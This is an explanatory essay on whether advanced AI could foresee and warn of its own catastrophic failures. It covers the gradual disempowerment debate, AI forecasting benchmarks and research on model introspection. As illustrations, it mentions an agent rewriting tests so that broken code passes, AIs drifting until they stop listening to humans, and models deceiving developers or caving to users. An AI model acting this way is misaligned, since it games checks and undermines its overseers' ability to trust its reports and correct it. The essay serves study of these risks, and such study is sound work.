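# Can advanced AI warn us about its own catastrophic failures, and would the advice be acted on?

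## What is the argument for asking AI about its own dangers in advance?

The advice argument is a claim in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. According to the argument, many of the catastrophes that researchers describe would happen in a world full of AI systems that are very good at analysis and prediction. People could ask those systems what is about to go wrong and how to prevent it. A catastrophe that a good analyst could foresee is therefore less likely than it looks, because somebody will ask about it and act on the answer.

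A failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system, or a society that relies on AI, could go badly wrong. A small example is a programming agent that rewrites the tests so that its broken code passes. Alignment means that an AI system reliably tries to do what the people it serves want. If a firm asks for fewer customer complaints, an aligned agent looks for faults in the product, while a misaligned one might take down the complaint form. Single-single alignment is the alignment of one AI system with one person or organisation, as when an AI representative votes a shareholder's shares the way she would want. It doesn't guarantee that a society full of such systems goes well. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, such as a system that could write a better tax code than a treasury's whole staff.

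### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest version of the advice argument comes from a dispute over gradual disempowerment, a failure mode in which humanity loses influence by small steps as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, set out the gradual disempowerment thesis with four co-authors in January 2025.

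The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without them. AI could remove that dependence without any AI system lying, plotting or seizing anything. A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, but one funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to, and AI may also give it better tools for shaping what its citizens believe. Meanwhile, managers and ministers who keep people in the work lose out to rivals who replace them with AI. Pressure from one part of society can also weaken resistance in another. For example, citizens might turn to the state to protect their wages, but the companies replacing them have growing sums to spend on lobbying the state and swaying the public.

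The early years might feel pleasant. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud said he expected the cost of almost every good and service to fall, with people enjoying "luxury apartments or something like that" while the machine economy grows. He expected the frightening phase to come later, once that economy had doubled enough times that land, power or some other basic resource became scarce and people had to compete for it.

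*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the economic argument. It grants that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own capital, and that superhuman AI could invest the income for them unless misaligned AI sabotaged it. If AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to humans. The essay adds that the owners might be a small fraction of humanity. The world would then be very unequal, but humans as such would not have lost control.

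Whoever is right about that, asking AI for advice should be especially likely to help with gradual disempowerment, because the failure is slow, happens in the open, and doesn't depend on AI systems deceiving anyone.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made that point in the online discussion that followed the paper. He doubted that the failure was plausible once developers had solved single-single alignment at little extra cost. He expected people to train AIs to give advice and to ask them about the consequences of different ways of governing organisations and aligning AI. If the AIs thought that a structure would end in total human disempowerment, he expected people to choose another. He could not believe that developers would solve alignment in any real sense and people would still fail to ask, either because they never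 got around to it or because no available AI would try to give good advice.

Suppose a company's board is considering a new charter under which an AI system would run the firm in pursuit of a mission statement. The board asks an AI adviser who will control the firm in fifteen years. The adviser predicts that by then no shareholder or director will have any practical way to overrule the system, so the board rejects the charter.

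In this example, Greenblatt relied on self-interest rather than public spirit. Shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their own power, and he expected that to be enough. He thought handing control to an AI that pursues some blend of everyone's preferences was so self-defeating that most people with power would be too shrewd to do it.

His more basic fallback argument draws on what the researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that AIs working for humans can copy, on their behalf, any strategy a rival AI might use to gain influence. Humans start out owning the capital, and AI makes it very easy to represent each person faithfully and in detail. Each person's AI representative therefore defends that person's share, and people end up with roughly the fraction of influence they began with, even if they never coordinate.

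Greenblatt wrote that problems that require coordination to resolve might be an exception. He also conceded that the argument wasn't airtight. In principle, everyone could seek power, damage everyone else's position in the process, and leave all humans with next to nothing, but he saw no plausible story in which that happens. He worried more about human power grabs, including ones in which the plotters manipulate other people's access to AI advisers.

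Duvenaud later called this "an obvious objection that we didn't directly address in the paper". In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he and Greenblatt then worked out where they differed. Greenblatt asked whether Duvenaud and his coauthors doubted that everyone would get an aligned AI, or expected disempowerment even if everyone had one. Duvenaud confirmed that they expected trouble even then, because fully aligned personal representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in our favor". He was not certain, and saw the open empirical question as whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

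Duvenaud illustrates the worry with his favourite analogy. Monkeys live in a large, valuable forest next to a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely work for them and can see what is happening. But the advocates can't always create wealth as freely as other humans do, so they become a small, weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then go broke from rent. The monkeys lose the forest even though their advisers are honest and far-sighted.

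Greenblatt and Duvenaud are closer than they sound in the thread. Greenblatt exempts coordination problems from his argument, and Duvenaud thinks these problems make up most of the danger. The two sides still disagree about how much of gradual disempowerment one board, ministry or shareholder could avert alone. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper with Duvenaud, thinks one could avert very little, and offered a model of two competing teams to show why.

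### Who asks, and what may the adviser answer?

Kulveit first replied to Greenblatt by asking who the "we" consulting the AI would be. Companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, and he thinks these institutions are much less aligned with human beings than they seem. He also doesn't accept that their leaders simply direct them. He thinks a chief executive or prime minister mostly serves the institution's goals, such as growth or a strong state, and gets status, money and some power in exchange. Much of this exchange is unconscious. On this view, whoever consults the AI does so on the institution's behalf, and is more likely to ask how to grow faster than whether humans will still be in charge in fifteen years.

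Kulveit also doubted that current AI systems are aligned with individuals at all, or that anyone is seriously trying to align them that way. He said the idea of an AI that is both wise and single-single aligned is incoherent. Presumably he meant that following a person's wishes conflicts with good judgement whenever those wishes are foolish or contradict one another.

Greenblatt answered that at least some people would keep power, even if others were deluded. He could imagine an organisation misleading outsiders, but he didn't believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before their own organisations had deluded them. This is a good answer to the claim that *all* humans lose control. It is much less reassuring for everyone else, because it would still be correct if only a few hundred well-advised owners kept their power.

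Access to advisers is therefore part of the problem. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) recommends mandatory interoperability. Regulators would require AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models' weights (the numbers set during training) and to the tools for training them further. Firms could then compete to align the same underlying model with different users, without the security risks of publishing it. If this worked, many more people could have an adviser that works for them.

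Kulveit's other reply was a short satire. In it, a wise and harmless AI confirms that society is on a path to gradual disempowerment, and that only a massive reform of government would avoid it. The AI then explains that it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching, and it offers mental health advice instead. The satire's point is that the measures developers use to make AI systems acceptable to the public, which are having them refuse certain requests, obey the law and work under monitoring, also limit which remedies an AI may discuss. But most of the reforms anyone has in mind, such as a different charter or a new statute, are legal to recommend. The limits would matter where the lawful route is closed, or where the overseers count ordinary political reform as destabilising.

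Another commenter, sketching how Kulveit's side might see things, suggested that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever human minds can do, will build what is profitable, which won't necessarily be superhuman at every task. Economic incentives may not produce AI that understands slow, society-wide failures, because that ability is hard to learn from existing data and current training methods do little to instil it.

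The counter-reply is that if an AGI can't solve such a problem, or even notice it and tell people to stop, then humans can't either, more or less by the definition of AGI. In that case, worrying about it now is pointless, and people should work on something more tractable.

That reply relies too heavily on the definition. AI systems could displace most workers without matching humans at everything. They could be excellent at software, sales and logistics and still be poor judges of what a constitution will do over thirty years, and the damage might be well under way before anyone had built a system that met the definition. Humans can also see the problem themselves, since six people wrote a paper about it, and any language model trained on enough recent text can probably recite the thesis. A board or a cabinet needs to know whether a particular charter or tax reform would lead to it, which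 is a narrower and much harder question. Neither humans nor AI systems have much of a track record on questions of that kind.

### Six conditions

Two years before this exchange, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, had considered the same idea in a comment and listed the ways it could fail. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* brought the comment up again in 2025. Barnett described how he thought AI was most likely to go wrong. The share of economic output that AI and robots produce rises from 10% to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire and hold power in name only. The AIs' values drift, and at some point they decide they would be better off if they stopped listening to humans.

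Barnett reasoned that because the scenario involves no major deception, people could use AI to predict the outcome in advance and ask how to soften it. This was his biggest reason for not putting the scenario's probability above 50%. But he thought the plan could fail in four ways. There might be no way to mitigate the failure. Finding one might take a superintelligence, and the harm might come before it exists. People might ignore the advice, or they might be unable to coordinate to follow it.

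His scenario took for granted that the AIs could see the danger and would be candid about it. Stated separately, those assumptions bring the total to six conditions, all of which have to hold if advice is to avert a catastrophe:

1. An AI system that people consult foresees the danger.
2. It reports the danger honestly.
3. A mitigation exists, that is, an action that makes the failure less likely or less harmful.
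4. The advice arrives early enough to use.
5. Someone with the power to act on the advice heeds it.
6. Everyone whose action is needed acts.

People may not heed a warning even when the AI foresees the danger and is completely honest about it. Krueger gave an example in his exchange with Greenblatt. An aligned AI tells its owner that it can build a successor that would win the competition for him but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. It asks whether he wants that, and he says yes. The need for joint action varies, since one board can reject a charter, but an arms race stops only if every serious participant stops.

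Some arithmetic shows why a chain like this deserves suspicion even when every link looks sound. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition has an 80% chance of holding and that the six are independent of one another. Then

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26,$$

so advice averts the catastrophe about one time in four. Where no joint action is needed, five conditions remain, and the figure is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. At 90% each, the six together come to 53%. To do better than a coin toss, each link has to hold about 89% of the time.

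These numbers are easy to misuse, because the conditions are almost certainly not independent. The formula that is always valid multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{all six}) = P(C_1)\times P(C_2 \mid C_1)\times \dots \times P(C_6 \mid C_1,\dots,C_5).$$

The figure for "someone heeds the advice" should be the chance of heeding it given that an AI has already foreseen the danger, reported it honestly and found a workable mitigation in time. That chance is probably higher than the chance of heeding AI advice in general. The conditions also share causes. A very capable and well-aligned AI is more likely to foresee the danger, admit it and find a remedy. A well-run government is more likely to listen and to get others to join in.

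Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, with each condition holding 95% of the time, or incompetent, with each holding 65% of the time. Each condition still holds 80% of the time on average, but the chance that all six hold rises from 26% to about 41%, because the conditions now tend to hold or fail together.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Early warnings leave time to act, but people discount them because they are speculative; by the time the evidence is overwhelming, there may be little time left. The most effective mitigations may also require the biggest sacrifices, making people with power least willing to adopt them. If we know only that each of the six conditions holds 80% of the time, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about how the conditions affect one another.

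The chain is also too pessimistic because it treats each condition as all or nothing and the whole sequence as a single attempt. People can ask again, and three independent tries at 26% would give about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. The tries may not be independent, though, since a cabinet that ignored the first warning is more likely than average to ignore the second. Advice that fails to prevent a harm can also still reduce it. If only a minority of people take good advice about protecting their savings and their votes, that minority keeps its influence and the rest lose some of theirs, which is bad but falls short of total disempowerment. Partial uptake helps less with other problems. If half the countries in a race to cut corners on AI oversight sign a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues.

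### Forecasts, advice and decisions

Asking an AI can mean at least three different things, and people making the advice argument sometimes conflate them. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A conditional forecast, the kind that matters most here, is a claim about what will happen if someone takes a given action, such as "if the board adopts this charter, there is a 70% chance that nobody will be able to overrule the system in fifteen years." Advice adds a recommendation, which requires some view of which outcomes are worth having.

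When Kulveit contrasted the 2023 comment with Barnett's more recent writing, Barnett replied that he still largely agreed with the comment but had been unclear about "disempowerment". He objects to AIs taking power by force, but he thinks it is probably good, or at least neutral, if humans willingly transfer power to AIs through legal and economic processes. So Barnett and Kulveit could believe the same forecast and still want opposite advice, and better forecasting would not resolve their disagreement.

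Krueger argued that organisations that only take advice from AI would be too slow to compete with those that let it make the decisions. Once AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, he said, waiting hours or weeks for humans to reach an informed decision is suicidal. Greenblatt replied that he had claimed only that people would ask AIs for advice, not that this should replace letting AIs run things. He thought that someone with a very capable and truly aligned AI would do even better to let it make all the decisions, and that what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

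Handing decisions to the AI answers the objection about slowness, but it also removes a safeguard. An owner who only takes advice can compare it with what happens and stop listening if it turns out badly. Once the AI makes the decisions, the owner needs some other way to find out whether it has started to serve someone else, and in practice that will often mean asking the same AI.

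## How well can AI systems forecast events, including the course of AI?

People will want to know how an AI adviser's earlier forecasts turned out before they base a company charter or a treaty on a new one. The record on ordinary questions about the next few months is now good enough to support the advice argument. There is hardly any record on catastrophes, for reasons that have more to do with probability than with AI.

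### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of fifty days, it should rain on about forty of them. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

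The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$B=(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ if it rains and $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$ if it stays dry. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Forecasters also have no reason to shade their opinions. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

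$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term is plain luck, which no forecaster can reduce. The first term disappears only when the forecaster states the true probability.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people whose records in forecasting tournaments are among the best. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

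The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI systems that uses superforecasters as the reference point. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet or vote on events. FRI adjusts the Brier score, $B$, for question difficulty and converts it into a Brier Index, $(1-\sqrt{B})\times 100$. Epoch AI explains that an index of 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

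As recently as October 2025, language models forecast less accurately than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Language models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

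AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model check the reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement because they often concern novel, one-off events.

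The claim of parity rests on limited human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Results from so few questions are noisy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, over 50 questions, a forecaster with substantial random error would still beat a perfect one 24% of the time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, whereas these worked largely alone. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is fair. FRI has announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

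The weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) measured how much that price helps. Without it, FRI's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than answering 50% to everything. With it they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market.

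If AI forecasters mainly repackage what human bettors already believe, they will be weakest on questions with no market price, such as who will control a firm in fifteen years. The advice argument depends on questions like these. Dominus cautions that a forecast's resemblance to a market price doesn't show how the system reached it, and FRI's baseline models lack the tools that the leading systems use. Still, the Financial Times found something similar when it tested an AI system on past decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, the system performed as well as the market, and its explanations cited market trackers as a main input.

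### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids some of these problems by using a live human team. Its ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, get three days for each question and can read one another's forecasts and comments, which the competing bots can't see. In spring 2026 the forecasters and the bots had 99 questions in common, on subjects such as petrol prices and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing.

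Metaculus compares the team of the ten best bots with the Pros by a head-to-head score. For an event that happens, it is

$$100\times\ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right).$$

The bots' average score against the Pros rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026. For scale, if the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 66%, and it happens, the bots score about −9.5. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, far too small a gap to distinguish from luck. The best individual forecasters are still human, but their lead has shrunk. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027, which now looks cautious.

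On 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was under 150 hours. The cup is open to anyone, so the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than those of stringent head-to-head contests.

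Together, these results strongly suggest that the best AI systems are about as good as the best people at forecasting events a few weeks or months away. They are also much cheaper and faster. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI firm FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. That strengthens one part of Greenblatt's case, that people with power would bother to ask. But a charter has to work for decades, and the cup covers only four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench lean towards the shortest horizons.

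### Testing forecasters on the past

Testing an AI adviser's fifteen-year forecasts directly would take fifteen years. A faster method is to ask it about events that have already happened and check whether it would have predicted them correctly.

When an AI is tested on past events, its training data may already contain the answers. A model trained on text from 2025 has probably been exposed to the result of the 2024 US election. Developers can use an older model and restrict its searches to older pages, but websites revise old articles without changing the date, and one sentence in a sidebar can reveal the result. The choice of question can also hint at the outcome. Hardly anyone in 2022 was asking whether Silicon Valley Bank would collapse the next spring, so including that question in a test written later suggests that something happened to the bank.

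Practice on past questions can also make a bot look better than it is. Developers can give it a snapshot of past data, change its instructions and rerun it on the same questions as often as they like. This is a good way to improve a forecaster, but it can also produce one that merely fits the last three years, because the developers have kept whichever instructions happened to suit those years.

Duvenaud suggested a more thorough approach in his interview with Wiblin. Researchers would train a model only on text written before some date, such as 1950, and ask it about the decades that followed. They could then score forecasts over twenty or thirty years without waiting for those years to pass. They could also describe a policy that a government adopted after that date and ask the model what would follow, which is close to what a board or cabinet would ask an adviser.

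Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI tools that help people anticipate events, also recommends models with strict cut-off dates, but notes that the details of existing attempts can pose problems. One likely problem is that much less text survives from before 1950 than from the internet age, so a model trained only on the older text will be weaker than a modern one. A poor result might then only reflect a lack of training data. A later preface or footnote in a scanned book could also spoil the test by revealing what happened after the cut-off. The people choosing the questions will know how the century went, which could influence what they ask. I still expect such tests to tell us more about long-range forecasting than another round of four-month questions.

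### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Forecasts about experiments are easier to check. If an AI predicts that training method A will work better than method B, researchers can test both. Such forecasts may also be the most useful kind for predicting the dangers of a particular model, since a developer choosing between two ways to train it would want to know beforehand which one would make it dangerous.

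Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models can predict which of two research ideas performs better on a set of benchmarks. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training. All 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after the underlying model's cut-off date, to reduce the chance that it had already seen the results. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers.

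On questions about language processing, the trained system picked the winner 64.4% of the time. The human experts, drawn from a group of 25, did so 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Over the full test set, the system reached 77% accuracy, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time without the special training, did no better than chance.

If experts can't tell which of two ideas will work, an adviser that is right two times out of three is useful. But the system learned from thousands of earlier comparisons in a field that publishes its results, and it was less accurate on unpublished ideas, at 63.6%. There is no similar collection of examples of societies that put AI in charge of their institutions. Predicting which method will get the higher benchmark score also differs from predicting whether a model will deceive its developers, where the model's knowledge of its own behaviour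 might matter too.

### Rare events

Imagine that two advisers each assess 100 independent projects that could end in disaster. The first gives every project a 1% chance of disaster and the second gives every project 3%. No disaster happens. The probability of that clean record is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

if the first adviser is right, and

$$0.97^{100}\approx 5\%$$

if the second is right. The record therefore favours the first adviser by a bit under 8 to 1.

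That is the strongest support the first adviser could get from 100 questions. A single disaster cuts the ratio to about 2.5 to 1. If the true figure is 3%, there is about a one-in-five chance that the record will still favour the adviser who said 1%. When the true probability is 3%, saying 1% worsens the Brier score by an average of only $(0.01-0.03)^2=0.0004$ per question, a fiftieth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. Yet a threefold difference in the risk of disaster could easily determine whether a project should go ahead.

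Forecasts of real catastrophes are even harder to test, because the catastrophes aren't independent. If all 100 projects rely on the same AI model and would fail for the same reason, they provide only one test. A clean record then has a probability of 99% on the first view and 97% on the second, so it barely helps us judge which view is right.

Forecasters usually estimate the chance of a rare event by starting with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and adjusting it for the case in hand. Metaculus builds this habit into its own bots by instructing them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The advice was sound for its spring tournament, where two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". It is much less sound for a failure mode that has never occurred and would end the status quo. Forethought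 observes that base rates help least on some of the most important questions.

People can put such questions to an AI anyway. *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which Hanania and a Metaculus director tried Metaculus's Autocast tool by asking whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Nobody can score the answer for a very long time.

Slow failures give forecasters more data. If gradual disempowerment happens, its progress should be measurable, for example in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages or the number of company decisions that no human reviews. An adviser that repeatedly predicts the next year's figures correctly deserves some trust about the year after. It could still be wrong about where the trend ends, because Duvenaud and his critics disagree largely about whether humans keep control *after* they stop earning wages.

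### Branches that nobody takes

A board that asks an AI what would happen under a new charter wants a conditional forecast. If the answer alarms the board into rejecting the charter, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right, so persuasive warnings are less likely to be tested.

Scoring only the forecasts whose conditions come about doesn't fully solve this, because boards that adopt the charter despite the warning will differ from boards that reject it. If they have better safeguards, the warning will look too pessimistic. If they are reckless, it may look accurate only because of their recklessness. The cleanest remedy is to choose between the options at random, as doctors do in a drug trial. That is reasonable for a hundred small decisions about how to monitor a programming agent, but no government will decide at random whether to give an AI control of its army.

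Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Failing companies may be the most eager to let an AI run them, so "if the firm adopts the charter, it will probably go bankrupt" could be true even if the charter does no harm. The board wants to know what the charter would *cause*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay drawing on conversations with FRI staff, describes one way an AI might get closer to that. The AI could forecast separately for every combination of background conditions and check whether the charter still makes a difference when everything else stays the same. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask of a person but only somewhat expensive to run on a machine. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

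The evidence on conditional forecasts is less encouraging than the tournament results. AI systems that FRI tested about a year before the essay appeared did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. The experts quoted in the essay expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters.

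FRI is now using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study the problem. A researcher can save a game, change one decision, and play both versions to the end many times to see how each turns out. This should at least show whether an AI can distinguish an ordinary forecast from a causal one. But it can't show whether skill at a game with fixed rules carries over to a society whose rules are changing.

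### The record on AI itself

The advice argument depends most on good forecasts of the course of AI, and skilled forecasters have done unusually badly on that subject. In FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made thousands of forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

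Waiting won't settle that disagreement. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving to 2100 and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%, so survival would barely favour either side. The short-run questions are more revealing. Both groups were badly surprised when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

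I think the experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress support their view on extinction a little, because someone who underestimates how fast AI improves will probably underestimate the dangers of powerful AI. But people can still misjudge the danger when they are right about the speed. A forecaster might expect AI to win every mathematics prize by 2030 and still think developers will keep it under control.

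Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. As an example, it says that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. One explanation is that these errors all come from a single mistake. Different AI abilities tend to improve together, so a forecaster who underestimates the general pace will get dozens of questions wrong at once, and may do better later. Another explanation is that the method that usually works best, starting from history and adjusting a little, fails for AI, where a simple theory about the effects of more computing power has done better.

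If forecasters have just had one long run of bad luck, a board can mostly trust its AI's next forecast. But if their method is at fault, an AI that has learned to forecast like a superforecaster will overestimate how much time the board has, despite its excellent record on elections and oil prices. The board can't fix this just by telling the AI to assume faster progress. FRI's experts said that when people try this, the AI raises its estimates on every AI-related question without really working out what faster progress would lead to.

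## Can an AI system predict its own failures?

Forecasters have a poor record on AI as a whole, but a developer about to release a model faces the narrower question of whether that model will do something terrible once millions of people use it. The obvious approach is to ask the model. Patients can report pain that no scan detects, and an AI system might likewise have information about itself that nobody else has.

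Suppose a programming agent sometimes rewrites tests so that its broken code passes. Its developer asks how often it will do this, and it answers "about 5% of the time". The estimate may come from what the agent read during training about programming agents in general. It may come from special access to its own workings, so that the answer depends on the same internal processes that will later produce the cheating. Or it may come from logs the developer showed it of its last thousand jobs, if it rewrote tests in fifty of them.

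Only special access would make the agent a better witness about itself than another AI would be, because a rival firm's model could read the same articles and the same logs. Researchers call this privileged access. Write $F$ for the failure, $Z$ for everything an outsider could learn by reading and measuring, and $R$ for the agent's report about itself. The report tells the outsider something new only if

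$$P(F\mid Z,R)\neq P(F\mid Z).$$

A true report can still fail this test. For example, "I sometimes make mistakes in long calculations" is accurate for most language models, so any of them could have said it about any other.

### Predicting its own answers

The best-known early evidence for privileged access came from a comparison between models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they hadn't yet given, such as whether the answer to a certain prompt would be an even number, what its second letter would be, or whether it would favour the option that brings in more money. The models had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

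Without extra training, models were bad at predicting their own behaviour, so the researchers fine-tuned each one, which means training it further on selected examples, in this case 30,000 facts about its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first and compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour barely improved its predictions after the first 10,000.

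The advantage may arise because the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why the advantage is so limited. The models couldn't predict the length of a long reply or the mood of a film review they would write, presumably because they can't compute a whole review in one step. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. This result is discouraging because caving to a doubtful user is closer to a real failure than the second letter of a word is.

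### Habits that nobody described

Developers would especially want to know about habits that training instilled by accident. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have particular tendencies, such as making risky decisions, and found in 2025 that the models could describe these tendencies when asked, without having been trained to describe them.

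The ability seems to require only a very simple mechanism. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced it with about the smallest adjustment to a model's weights that the standard method allows. A single direction in the model's internal activity accounted for nearly all of the new behaviour. Training may simply push the model towards an idea such as "risky", which then affects both its choices and its description of itself.

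If so, asking a model about its habits should work best for habits that have a simple name and show up often, and less well for failures that need an unusual combination of circumstances. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the self-awareness was specific to each domain and didn't appear everywhere.

### Injected thoughts

Researchers can test a self-report more directly by changing something inside the model and checking whether the report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind, which Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey recorded the network's pattern of activity for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average pattern for other words. He then added the result to the network's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it reported noticing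 a thought before it mentioned the word, and identified the thought correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 control trials, where Lindsey injected nothing, it never claimed to notice one. But when he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual without first explaining that thoughts might be injected, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. A developer who relied on the model to volunteer a warning would therefore miss nearly all such cases.

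Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such models are detecting the injection. In Lindsey's design, something was odd in exactly the trials where the model's internal state had been altered, so a model could answer correctly just by noticing that something was odd. They therefore added trials in which they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two openly available models that had reproduced Lindsey's basic result often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. The researchers couldn't run the test on Anthropic's Claude, which might do better.

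*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, found internal features behind the ability in Google's Gemma 3 27B. One set of features responds to the injection and suppresses another set that otherwise produces the answer "no". Training seems to make the model underreport injections. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

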